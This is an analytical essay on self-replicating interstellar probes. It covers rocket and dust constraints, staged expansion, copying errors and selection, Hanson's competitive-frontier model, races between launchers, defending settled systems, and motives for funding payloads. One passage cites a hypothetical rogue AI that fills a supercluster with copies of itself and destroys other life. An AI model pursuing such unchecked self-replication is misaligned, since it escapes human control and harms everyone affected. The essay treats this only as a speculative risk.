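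Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies as the two weakest assumptions in their design. Launch mass depends exponentially on rocket efficiency. They assume that a fission rocket can extract 90% of the theoretical energy of its fuel. At 50%, the launch mass for a 30-gram replicator braking from 0.5c would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,400 tonnes. The plan would still be feasible, because launching would take a little over two days instead of half an hour.

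Dust is a more serious problem for the fastest probes. The researchers warn that if there were ten times as many large grains, reaching anything beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would become problematic. At 0.99c, their formula does give about 700 trillion launches for each of the farthest galaxies. But the slower probes, which now need fewer than two launches per galaxy, would need fewer than 1,024. The fusion plan would then take about four months at most, so the warning seems too pessimistic for slow probes.

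Two practical changes to the route could each add about one more generation of copying. Dust is much denser inside galaxies, so probes may have to launch from staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention aiming at clusters or superclusters and spreading out from there, which could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

### What extra stops buy

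A line of probes that stops to build new launchers can reach much farther than a probe that makes only one flight. As the universe expands, a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, but a successor launched from a stop starts again at full speed. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) reports Armstrong's calculations of the gain. Measured by where galaxies are today, a probe launched once at 0.5c can reach 1.24 billion parsecs. With a stop every billion years, the line can reach 2.31 billion, or 86% farther. Stopping more often adds almost nothing, since even continuous re-acceleration would extend the range only to 2.36 billion. At 0.8c, stopping every billion years adds 60%.

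Reachable volume grows with the cube of distance, so an 86% increase in range multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by about 6.5, from 116 million to 750 million. A fission probe that makes these stops can therefore reach almost as many galaxies as a fusion probe that makes none. Launchers with slow probes gain the most from stopping.

The number of generations stays far below the thousands or millions that short hops need, though well above two or three. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. At that rate, a line of probes covers about 95% of its eventual range in 50 billion years, after about 50 stops. Ord also finds that nothing can cross from one group to the next after about 150 billion years, which limits the line to roughly 150 stops.

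Stops also reduce the number of probes needed to allow for losses to dust. That number grows exponentially with the length of a flight, but a waypoint can replace the probes lost on the previous leg. With ten times the dust, a single flight at 0.99c to the farthest galaxies would need 700 trillion probes, while ten equal legs would need about 31 each. Sandberg notes that a waypoint needs few resources because it has to launch only one probe onwards, plus spares. However, convenient stopping places may be hundreds of millions of light years apart, because galaxies cluster around huge voids.

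Sandberg also recommends gathering resources nearby before launching probes to distant targets. In his example, one group sends probes at 0.83c to a target 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A second group can only reach 0.55c and would need 361 years. But if it spends a few years or decades collecting resources from its neighbourhood, it can launch probes fast enough to arrive after 214 years. He thinks this initial expansion makes sense even without a competitor.

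Models of expansion across the universe often assume frequent stops without tracking individual probes. In the model in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022), each newly settled galaxy launches probes at every other galaxy within a certain range. The frontier therefore moves at nearly constant speed relative to the galaxies it passes, which a coasting probe could not do. A map of more than 40,000 galaxies in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) illustrates how well a smooth frontier approximates this branching pattern. Olson points out that such an expansion does not require stable goals, because it continues as long as the settlers of each galaxy see some value in settling the next, even if their reasons have changed.

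A more radical option is for probes to copy themselves in flight. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe lies inert for nearly the whole journey and starts to spread through the galaxy only after it arrives. Another probe might gather matter along the way, multiply, and arrive as a fleet wide enough to reach every part of the galaxy at once. If it left 10,000 years later at the same speed, the inert probe's offspring would have spread at most 10,000 light years by the time the fleet arrived. The galaxy is perhaps 100,000 light years across, so the fleet would get most of it. The minds on board could also use the journey to improve their engines. Speeding up from 0.99c to 0.999c would save 9 million years over a billion light years.

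Collecting material along the way is difficult because of the energy it takes. A probe has to either accelerate the material to its own speed or stop, refuel and start again. A probe at 0.999c has about 3.5 times the kinetic energy of one at 0.99c but is less than 1% faster, so a detour that lengthens the route by 1% cancels the gain. Even with occasional full stops, the average speed might remain above 0.9c.

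If probes copied themselves in flight, long flights would no longer mean few generations. At 0.99c, time on board passes about seven times more slowly, so a flight of a billion light years would last about 140 million years for the probes. If they copied themselves once every 1,000 years, the time Barlow allows for building at each stop, that single flight would contain about 140,000 generations.

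### Length of a line and number of copies

High fan-out shortens the lines of descent but does not reduce the total number of copies. If every star gets one replicator, the total equals the number of stars, whatever the route. If each galaxy has 250 billion stars, Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for the Milky Way, the galaxies within reach at 0.5c contain about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars and those within reach at 0.99c about 10²¹. *A Map of the Universe*, the source of their galaxy count, estimates that radio signals sent today will eventually pass 2 × 10²¹ stars.

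The number of copying errors depends on the total number of copies, *N*, while the chance that a particular site inherits an error depends on the number of generations leading to it, *n*. If each act of copying has a chance *μ* of introducing a heritable error, about *μN* copies will have a new error. The chance that the site inherits at least one error is about *μn*, as long as *μn* is small. For example, with an error rate of one in a trillion and 10²⁰ copies, about 100 million copies will have a new error, whatever the route of expansion. After three generations, about three sites in a trillion will have inherited an error, compared with about one in a thousand after a billion generations.

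A designer who can tolerate some faulty sites should therefore worry mainly about the length of the lines of descent. If a single bad copy could do widespread damage, the total number of copies matters more. High fan-out does not help with this, and it can concentrate the damage because an error in the first probe to settle a galaxy passes to all of that galaxy's stars.

Barlow, following Wiley, compares probe replication to cell division in the human body and finds the comparison reassuring. Filling the Milky Way takes about 4 × 10¹¹ replications, far fewer than the about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human lifetime. The comparison is not reassuring for the reachable universe, where 10²⁰ copies would match the cell divisions in 10,000 lifetimes, many of which would include cancer.

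The total number of full copies can also fall without shortening the lines of descent. Barlow suggests that, once probes have explored the first million or so systems, each site that continues the expansion should launch only about ten full probes and survey the other nearby stars with probes that cannot reproduce. This reduces the number of full copies by a factor of about 1,000, but the longest lines still run to about 1,000 generations. He also proposes a software limit on how many generations the factories may produce, which for this scheme could not be much lower than 1,000.

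Selection has more effect over more generations because small advantages compound. If one lineage leaves 1% more surviving offspring per generation than another, it is 3% more numerous after three generations. After 1,000 generations it would be about 21,000 times as numerous if sites never ran out. Armstrong and Sandberg use this difference to argue against Robin Hanson's prediction that interstellar settlers will evolve towards rapid expansion and leave nothing for later use. Hanson's model assumes short jumps and many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg see far less opportunity for that evolution when there are only two rounds of copying.

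## Competition at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a race for empty star systems in which nobody can restrain the settlers. He concluded that the settlers who stay in front will be those who devote all their resources to doing so. On that view, a payload is a handicap, and lineages that carry one should disappear from the frontier.

### Hanson's model

Hanson calls a star system an *oasis* and the craft that settles it a *seed*, which here means a self-replicating probe. A seed lands, its colony grows on local material, and the colony launches seeds of its own. Suppose that each seed flies a distance *x* at speed *v*, and that *T* years pass between one landing and the next. The flight takes *x/v* years, so the colony has *T − x/v* years to grow before it launches. Write *R* for the resources it has by then, after paying for its launchers, *C* for the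 cost of one seed, and *A* for the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive. On average, the number of seeds that arrive safely is:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A)

The lineage advances at speed *x/T*. Colonists at the leading edge maximize *x/T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

If *G* is below 1, the lineage shrinks and dies out. If *G* is above 1, the colonists have surplus offspring, so any who launch a little sooner or aim a little farther will pull ahead and still survive. This continues until nobody at the front has a surplus. At a stable leading edge, therefore, only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found a new colony, regardless of how many it launches.

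The result depends on four main assumptions:

- Settlers have varied values, or values that can change, so some of them behave differently from others.
- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so the first seed to land keeps the system.
- The race goes on long enough for the fastest behaviour to take over the front.

Hanson also holds technology constant and ignores differences in the resources needed to defend a system. He does not claim that all this is likely. A decade later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he gave at least a 5% chance that similar assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

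The same chapter explains how colonies might become free to act on their own values. While the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun settlers who break the rules. Once growth slows, it can no longer catch settlers who are already moving away fast enough. A launching civilisation that wants every probe to follow one plan therefore has to ensure this before its growth slows.

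### Which colonies lead

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. Its seeds fly 50 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 100 years, and one in 20 survives. The table compares colonies that wait for different lengths of time and then launch everything at once.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Seeds that survive (G) | Years per generation | Speed of advance |
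|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 0.25c |
| 50 | 32 | 1.6 | 150 | 0.33c |
| 43 | 20 | 1 | 143 | 0.35c |
| 25 | 6 | 0.3 | 125 | 0.40c |

The 25-year colonists are the fastest, but each of their colonies leaves only 0.3 successors on average. A million such colonies would die out after about 12 generations, having advanced 600 light years. The 100-year colonists multiply fiftyfold each generation but still lose because they arrive late. When the 50-year colonists have covered 10,000 light years, the 100-year colonists are 2,500 light years behind and find the good systems taken.

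The 50-year strategy therefore leads the frontier, ahead of the 100- and 25-year ones. But its colonists leave with 32 seeds, which is more than they need. Any of their descendants who leave after 43 years, with exactly 20 seeds, will overtake them, and any who leave earlier will die out.

If a payload increased the resources needed to build each seed by 1%, a colony would have to grow for another 52 days to build 20 seeds, which would slow the lineage by 0.1%. After crossing the 100,000 light years of the galaxy, the lineage would be 100 light years, or two hops, behind a lineage of pure replicators. If each colony used half its resources for telescopes before launching, it would launch ten years later, and the lineage would be about 6,500 light years behind.

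A directive that increased the resources needed to build a seed by a trillionth would delay each generation by about half a millisecond. Over the 2,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy, the total delay would be less than a second.

Settlers at the frontier might equip their seeds with more than the bare minimum. If a better shield halved the danger per light year, about one seed in 4.5 would survive the flight instead of one in 20, so the colony could justify using up to 4.5 times as many resources on each. Sturdiness is worth more when a seed is less likely to survive. In Hanson's illustration, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating are worth as much as a trillion plain ones. Competition therefore favours devoting substantial resources to equipment that helps a seed survive, and a small directive would require very little by comparison.

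### Spreading first and spending later

A payload slows a lineage only if the colony spends resources on it before launching its seeds. In Shulman's race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, the Eudaimonians avoid this delay by turning to welfare only after they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. Shulman suggests that if the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and nothing was wasted, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

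In a comment on Shulman's argument, Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. To do so, the group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and leave its star systems alone until they were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

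Shulman seems right about this, at least for a fixed instruction. A probe needs no willpower to follow a rule such as "when every system in range has an occupant, stop launching and start the other program." But it must be able to detect when the condition holds, and the rule must still be intact by then.

Hanson had already discussed this possibility in a passage on "staying behind". If every colonist cared only about the race, the regions far behind the front would contain abandoned colonies and the wreckage of failed seeds. But a lineage can remain competitive for a long time even if it sometimes diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stay far behind the front. Those colonists could then fill the region, because most of the neighbouring systems would be empty. Because competition selects only weakly against this behaviour, the long-run population of the interior would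 depend on whatever the leading colonists happened to leave behind, which Hanson thinks could be fairly arbitrary.

This is encouraging for someone designing a payload. In the best-known model of ruthless expansion, directives that start late can still determine what most of the settled volume looks like. Starting too late is risky, however. Hanson notes that the earlier colonists begin to stay put, the more of the deserted systems around them they can claim. Eudaimonians who waited until the last galaxy had an occupant might find that less patient settlers had taken over the regions behind them.

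A payload could even arrive in a second wave. Hanson compares the first settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks, because they use resources that support rapid growth and ignore those that support only slow growth, such as most starlight. He concedes that slower waves of settlers with quite different values might follow and use what remains. A wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume. Later settlers could use the remaining resources only if the first wave left nobody behind to defend them.

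A separate worry is how many resources the Eudaimonians themselves would have to burn. The extreme cases Shulman describes include taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of reaching the frontier. He expects the Eudaimonians to do such things early on, where they noticeably increase speed. As the reachable universe fills up and there is less left to win, he expects them to stop, but the Locusts would have no reason to.

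Sandberg puts a limit on the resources that launching faster probes can use up. At speeds so extreme that the faint background radiation of space would begin to create particles around the probe, the launchers would need to harvest a region 464 times as wide as they need for 87% of the speed of light, with 100 million times the volume. One solar system has enough resources for the slower launch, so the faster one would take at most about 100 million solar systems, or a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. Speed alone therefore can't cause large-scale waste, but rivals who have all reached the maximum practical speed could keep launching extra probes in the hope that one gets lucky, and there is no natural limit to how many they could launch.

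### How much room selection has

Armstrong and Sandberg reply to Hanson that two rounds of copying leave selection little time to act. Their argument depends on how far a probe can fly. Their probes cross billions of light years, while Hanson assumes in his later chapter that nobody can build a probe that travels a million light years quickly and reliably.

Hanson's equations favour long hops under some conditions. If the danger per light year is constant and colonies keep growing at the same rate, a colony sending seeds twice as far needs 400 instead of 20 and must stay twice as long, so it advances at the same speed. But each stop also takes time for braking and resources for building launchers, however long the hop. Longer hops require fewer stops over the same distance, and Hanson finds that colonists at the leading edge would wait to launch until local growth had begun to slow.

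A line of probes that stops every billion years to build new launchers adds 50 to 150 generations, which is too few to revive Hanson's argument. A lineage that leaves 1% more surviving offspring per generation would be 1.6 times as numerous after 50 generations and 4.4 times after 150, a noticeable shift but far from a takeover. A lineage with an advantage of one part in a trillion would gain almost nothing. The reply to Hanson's argument therefore still holds for staged travel between galaxies. It does not hold for short hops from star to star or for copying in flight, because both can involve many thousands of generations.

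A more serious limit of the reply is that it does not cover differences that exist at launch. It shows only that new kinds of behaviour have little time to evolve afterwards. If two groups with different values launch probes at the same galaxies, the faster group can take all of them in a single generation. Sandberg later acknowledged that the plan for reaching every galaxy did not aim for maximum speed, and that competition within a civilisation might lead to other strategies. He went on to analyse such a race.

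### Races between launchers

Sandberg imagines two groups that start from the same place at the same time, with the same technology, and can see each other's plans. The richer group wins everything because it sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival and uses its extra resources to make them faster.

The size of the advantage follows from a simple formula. Suppose that a group builds probes out of a fraction *f* of its mass and converts the rest perfectly into energy for launching them. The probes then travel at:

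v = c √(1 − f²)

A group that uses half its mass for probes launches them at 0.866c. A group with twice the resources needs only a quarter of its mass for the same number of probes and can launch them at 0.968c. Ignoring cosmic expansion, its probes arrive at a galaxy a billion light years away about 120 million years earlier. Even with only 1% more resources, they would arrive nearly four million years earlier. Unless two rivals have almost exactly equal resources, the difference between them will matter far more than the resources used by a small directive.

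The poorer of two competing groups has its best chance if it surprises its rival. It could send fewer, faster probes to a few valuable targets, but a richer rival that knew the plan could do the same and still win. Both groups therefore have reasons to keep their plans secret and choose targets at random. Dust and radiation also limit how fast probes can travel, and once both groups reach that limit, spending more won't make their probes faster. The poorer group might then gamble on probes that will probably fail, or launch early and in secret.

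Launching early has a price if technology is still improving. Sandberg calculates when a delay pays off. Over a distance *L*, a probe with speed *v₂* can leave later than a slower one with speed *v₁* and still arrive first, as long as the delay is less than:

L (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion arrives about a year sooner, so it is worth waiting up to a year to gain that speed. Two well-informed rivals might therefore both delay launching until their technology stops improving.

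The same formula gives the head start a probe needs to offset the speed it loses by carrying a payload. If a directive slows a probe by one part in a trillion, as Shulman supposes, the probe loses 0.01 year over ten billion light years, so it must launch just under four days earlier. For a fusion probe that brakes from 0.8c by rocket, adding a trillionth to the mass slows it by less than that, and the head start needed is about four hours. This is shorter than the six hours that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for launching the whole fleet. Equipment that weighed 1% of the replicator would require a head start of almost five million years.

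Whether a four-day lag matters depends on where the rivals start. If they begin ten light years apart, each is closer to half of the distant galaxies, in most cases by several light years. With a lag of four days, or about 0.01 light year, the slower civilisation loses only the galaxies that are almost equally far from both, so its share falls from 50% to 49.95%. A lag of one light year would reduce its share of the farthest galaxies to 45%, and a lag of ten would leave it with none of them.

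A slower group's starting position protects it much less against a rival in the same solar system. If their launchers are one light-hour apart, a speed penalty of one part in a trillion outweighs the difference in position after about 100 million light years. Beyond that distance, the faster group arrives first everywhere, unless the slower one launched a few days earlier or chance events along the way change the order. A light payload is therefore a negligible burden when rivals start from neighbouring stars, but when they start from the same system, the success of the group carrying it may depend on who launches first.

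### Holding a settled system

Spreading first and using resources later works only if settlers can keep what they take. Sandberg assumes they can, because a civilisation able to convert matter into energy could also destroy its own resources. A defender about to lose could dissipate everything, and the invader would have fought for nothing, so anyone who wanted the resources would have no reason to attack.

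Sandberg points out that a defender's threat to burn the system's resources does not deter an invader who wants something else, such as to get rid of the defender. The threat also requires machinery that a newly landed probe has not yet built. And a defender who was keeping the system for future happy lives would lose those lives whether the invader took the resources or the defender burned them.

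Hanson instead reasons that sending seeds between stars takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed colony would use more than it yielded. He is less sure about long-range weapons, which might need few resources but would probably destroy a system without delivering its resources to the attacker.

Millidge (2025) examines those weapons in a war between two neighbouring galaxies whose civilisations have mature technology and control all the energy of their stars. The attacker could combine the output of a whole galaxy into a laser beam of 10³⁵ watts. The beam would blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, based on Millidge's figure of 10³² joules for the energy that holds the planet together, though he states ten microseconds. It would arrive without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, would have to aim using light that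 left its targets five million years before the beam arrived. Stars would still be easy to hit because their orbits are predictable, but it would be hard to hit habitats that change course at random.

The attacker could also throw objects at nearly the speed of light and have them steer towards their targets as they approached. The defender might see these coming, because at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive more than a quarter of a million years after the light from their launch. The defender would then only have to blind them and push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would be at an even greater disadvantage, because its braking would take thousands of years and be highly visible. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, although he says that he is not a physicist and could be wrong on specifics. He makes exceptions for attackers with ideological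 motives and for young civilisations, which an attacker might destroy in a first strike with few resources.

Rob Wiblin, who retold Millidge's argument for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. A land grab lasting a few million years would then decide who holds the galaxy's resources for the rest of time. He adds that an attacker who only wanted to stop a neighbour from doing something could probably do so with fewer resources through trade or negotiation.

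The argument is weaker for neighbouring star systems, where lineages within one galaxy would meet. Across ten light years, an attacker's information is only 20 years out of date when a beam arrives. Ignoring gravity, a habitat that can change its velocity by one kilometre per second could stray from its expected path by only about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun in 20 years, compared with about 17 light years in five million years. Warning of an object travelling at 90% of the speed of light falls from a quarter of a million years to 13 months. The attacker is weaker too, since the full output of one star like the Sun would take several days to destroy a planet like the Earth, but most of the defender's advantage in Millidge's war comes from distance, which is small between neighbours.

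The outcome is also uncertain when two probes arrive at nearly the same time. In the colonies described earlier, which doubled their resources every ten years, a four-day lead would make the first arrival less than 0.1% larger than the second. Hanson expects developed colonies to repel invaders, but the first arrival would not yet be one. Sandberg estimates that settlers would need about 40 years to put a system's resources to use, so probes that landed within that time of each other might have to fight or make a deal.

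If conquest takes few resources, a colony can never safely divert resources from defence to its purpose, however long it waits. A colony that devoted half its resources to happy lives would have half as much for defence as a neighbouring pure replicator of the same size, which has no other use for its resources. The colony would have to postpone its purpose for as long as anyone could reach it, or use up its resources quickly, as Shulman suggests.

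If destruction is the only easy form of attack, the threat is narrower. A pure replicator gains nothing from destroying a system unless it can resettle it afterwards, so the main danger comes from rivals who object to what the payload does. As a defence, Millidge recommends spreading out into moving habitats and treating anything built around a star as expendable. This uses energy less efficiently and would reduce what the payload achieves, but the colony could still pursue the payload's purpose.

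If defence is strong enough, owners can stop competing altogether. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future", one that competition steers in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He names a world government, strong coordination between powers, and a strong, lasting advantage for defenders. The last requires no agreement. His example of it is the hunter-gatherers of remote islands such as the Andamans, who kept their way of life while farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents, because farmers long had no way to reach them by sea.

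Cosmic expansion will eventually put every group of galaxies in that position, since nothing will be able to cross between them. Settlers who wanted to could compete hard until then and live by their own values afterwards. This isolation would not protect star systems from others in the same group, and Assadi doubts whether people would give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future. He also points out that competition can change what the competitors want. If that happens before the isolation begins, the isolation will protect the settlers' changed goals instead of their original ones.

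## Why anyone would launch either kind of probe

A race between settlers starts only if someone has a reason to launch probes, and that reason determines whether the probes carry a payload. Armstrong and Sandberg list five motives that they expect to apply to most advanced civilisations. Gregory Matloff, a physicist who works on interstellar propulsion, adds several more in *Von Neumann probes* (2022). Almost none of these motives call for a pure replicator, and a few do not call for self-replication at all.

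### What each motive requires

| Motive | What the probe has to carry | Does it have to replicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Settlers, or a directive to create them | Yes, to settle many stars |
| Escape | The fugitives, probably as data | No |
| Preventing settlement or escape | A directive to police | Yes |
| Insurance against catastrophe | People and knowledge to start again | Only for many refuges |
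| Pre-empting rivals | A directive to hold territory, or possibly nothing | Yes |
| Remembrance after death | A message or an archive | Only for a wide audience |
| Reproduction | Embryos or copies of minds | Only for many colonies |
| Observation | Plans for instruments and a transmitter | Yes, for large surveys |
| Spreading life | Microbes or genes | No |
| Influencing cosmic evolution | A directive for a shared project | Yes |

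The first five rows come from Armstrong and Sandberg. Their would-be settlers include total utilitarians, who want the universe to contain as much welfare as possible, space enthusiasts such as the British Interplanetary Society, and some religious groups. A pure replicator would disappoint nearly all of them, since it leaves behind mines and factories but no people. Matloff's idea of probes as a means of reproduction is much the same as settlement. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* recounts that he follows Tipler in describing a probe that carries fertilised human eggs, builds habitats and has robots raise the children.

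A criminal or persecuted group might only want to escape. It could aim at the edge of the reachable universe and fly so fast that no pursuer could catch up once the dominant group worked out the direction. It could also scatter too many probes for anyone to chase them all. The fugitives would have to build a home when they landed, but they would not have to copy the probe, and Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that they would settle much of the universe. A dominant group determined to stop them would have to get everywhere first. Fear of a few fugitives could therefore lead it to fill the universe with police probes, even if it had no other use for the territory.

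A civilisation around a few stars could lose everything to a nearby supernova, and one that fills a galaxy could still destroy itself in a war. Probes sent as insurance against these risks also need a payload containing enough of the civilisation to restart it.

Pre-emption is the only motive that a pure replicator might serve. Suppose every civilisation would be content to leave the universe empty, but each fears that another will take it and use the resources against them. Each also knows that the others share this fear and that its own defensive launch would look like an attack. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that nobody has a good reason to wait. A pure replicator could keep a rival out by arriving first and using everything up, but it would keep its own launchers out too. A directive to hold the system and leave it mostly untouched would weigh almost nothing and would preserve the resources.

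Engineers usually assume the purpose is observation. Borgue and Hein require their probe to send data back to Earth as well as copy itself, and Ellery gives both scientific curiosity and military intelligence as reasons to explore.

The other motives Matloff suggests are more speculative. One is that a civilisation might want others to remember it after its death. Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) is sceptical, arguing that the Romans built monuments because they expected short lives, and that a society that lasts for aeons may not care about being remembered. The objection is fair for a society that feels secure, but not for one that knows its end is near and wants to explain what happened.

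Spreading life doesn't require self-replicating probes, because microbes multiply by themselves after they land. Project Genesis, a proposal by the physicist Claudius Gros, would send gene factories or frozen cells to planets that could support life but have none. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article suggested mass-producing small sail craft in the home system and making them unable to replicate afterwards, to avoid releasing machines whose descendants might evolve.

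Finally, someone might launch probes to build structures large enough to change how the universe develops. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, gives the examples of a brain a billion light years across and a rearrangement of matter that would slow the separation of distant regions. Of the motives listed, this motive requires the most goal preservation, because settlers at a great many sites would have to keep working to the same plan.

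### Who would pay for a payload

A motive leads to a launch only if somebody will fund it. In the comments beneath Shulman's argument about the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, a critic questioned whether anyone would build probes to create happiness in distant galaxies, since the builders would gain nothing personally and probes that only reproduced would be easier to make. Shulman answered that the first launch would require a huge mobilisation of resources, and that bare replication is not an exciting cause to support. A payload could give backers more than bare replication would, by providing defence, sending back resources from nearby stars and information from farther away, and creating things they value in places from which nothing will return.

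A pure replicator is easier to build than a probe that also carries a payload, but for most payloads the difference is small once the replicator has full closure, meaning it can produce everything it needs to copy itself. A probe meant to promote welfare is harder to build because somebody has to work out what its directive should say.

Shulman's point about mobilisation is strongest for an early launch. Accelerating the 13.6-tonne fusion probe to 0.8c takes about 8 × 10²⁰ joules, even with a perfectly efficient launcher. That is more than the world now uses in a year, so the organisers would need many supporters. A civilisation that captured all the Sun's light would collect the same amount in about two millionths of a second, and a single eccentric might then be able to launch a Locust probe alone. The unpopularity of pure replicators therefore protects against them only temporarily.

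The critic also doubted that interstellar travel could ever bring physical resources back to its backers. Shulman replied that cargo could return on slow orbits over millions of years. Fuel would not prevent this, because Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket could accelerate a cargo to 1% of the speed of light and stop it again using about a fifth of the starting mass as fuel. At that speed, a journey of 10,000 light years would take a million years. A government might prefer such shipments to founding colonies that it could not control, but it would have to expect to still exist when they arrived.

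One reason to launch probes is to get information back sooner. Axel Kowald's *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* describes a series of steps that could each justify its own cost. Remotely controlled machines build a Moon base, autonomous ones mine asteroids and make their own parts, and later ones fly to neighbouring stars to build telescopes or an early-warning post. Giving those probes the plans to copy themselves would then take very little extra effort.

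Kowald thinks that intelligent beings would pay for probes to explore their neighbourhood, but not for probes that can replicate indefinitely. They would learn less from each additional star, and each would be less likely to hold a threat. His probes would also take 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light years away. He guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most, even without ageing, and that they prefer projects that finish within their lifetimes.

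His limit depends on the probes being slow. A probe that flew directly to its target at 0.8c could report from 1,300 light years away within 3,000 years. But no probe could report from even the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, in that time. Unless people live for millions of years, they could personally benefit from probes to only a small part of the reachable universe.

Backers can still care about what exists beyond that distance. Some might want strangers to live happily there, while others might want copies of themselves. The critic suggested that investors could pay for simulations of their own minds in private digital paradises. Because a stored mind weighs so little, a probe can carry a selfish payload as easily as a benevolent one.

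Selfish payloads might also do harm. The critic worried that some private worlds would include sadism, or simulated wildlife that really suffered. Shulman expected that creating happiness would take few enough resources that people would do it to offset the suffering, much as they buy carbon offsets, and that programs could imitate pain convincingly without feeling it. Both remedies depend on people choosing to use them, and an offset doesn't help whoever suffers in the simulation.

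The critic's point about personal benefit assumes that each person decides alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how an agreement could change the outcome. Imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the same amount of the shared good, and places almost no value on anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, everybody chooses simulations. If they all agree to switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which is worth 1,000 times as much to them. Everyone gains from such an agreement whenever the number of participants is larger than the ratio between the value they place on their own simulations and the value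 they place on the shared good.

Each person would still prefer to keep their own galaxy for simulations while the others switch to producing the shared good. Taxes could prevent this free-riding, as they do for public goods today. Voluntary contracts look harder, because a person might even alter their own mind to stop valuing the shared good and so avoid contributing. An agreement would also change little if people always devoted a fixed share of their resources to each kind of good, as many people roughly do now. Finally, the good that everybody values might turn out to be worthless.

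Trade could also work without a shared good. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* considers a mostly self-interested population that trades with a minority who want to do good. Distant galaxies seem well suited to such a deal because they offer self-interested people so little. So although the critic has a point about individuals, a state that can tax its members or a minority that can trade with the rest could well pay for a benevolent payload.

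### Why one willing group is enough

A launch does not require most people to want one. Armstrong and Sandberg object that arguments against expansion usually assume a "uniformity of motive", in which everyone able to expand, and able to stop others from expanding, prefers not to. Hart made the point in 1975 with imaginary inhabitants of a planet of Vega. Their lack of interest in space travel might explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants did the same in 599,000 BC and every later millennium, or why nobody came from Procyon or Sirius. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Wright and colleagues call the mistake of assuming such uniformity the "monocultural fallacy".

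Restraint has to be extremely reliable to work. If 1,000 groups decide independently and each has a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them hold back is about one in 23,000. For an even chance, each would need to be 99.93% reliable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) similarly argues that a mechanism that destroyed 99% of civilisations before they expanded would do little to explain why we see none. Olson adds that those who expand will end up with essentially all the resources, however unusual they are.

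Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which a single bad actor can ruin an arrangement that suits everyone else. He imagines a rogue AI that fills a supercluster with copies of itself, and thinks its reasons would not matter. Even careful people might send out probes that destroy other life without noticing, as a construction crew destroys an anthill.

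The argument gives a strong reason to expect that somebody will launch a probe, but it doesn't make good payloads more likely than bad ones. Among enough groups, there may be one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another that wants only to spread. We can't tell from the empty sky which kind is more common, or whether other civilisations chose not to launch, because there may be no other civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds a substantial chance that we are alone.

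### How restraint could still hold

Groups within one civilisation share information and may live under the same laws, so their decisions are not independent. A good argument or an effective police force could restrain many of them at once.

Sagan and Newman argue, as *Cosmological thinking* (2010) summarises, that any species clever enough to build self-replicating probes would see that they might consume the galaxy. Olson replies that this counts against only one kind of instruction, to reproduce forever, which would not be useful to anyone. He seems right that the argument leaves most uses of the technology open. Shared prudence might prevent people from deliberately launching pure replicators, but it gives them less reason to reject probes that are told when to stop.

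A civilisation might also have stopped expanding by the time it could launch. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that exponential growth cannot last, so a civilisation must either slow down or collapse. This is a good objection to the idea that population pressure would drive settlement, but a weaker one to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which a stable civilisation around one star could carry out once, in a few decades.

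The remaining option is enforcement, but international law does not look promising. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) concludes from precedents on Earth that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed and that new space agencies may have little authority over states. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a stricter system. Every probe that left the solar system would have to carry an artificial intelligence to enforce a short list of rules, and launches might have to wait until people had settled on them. Forethought acknowledges that a bad set of rules could become permanent.

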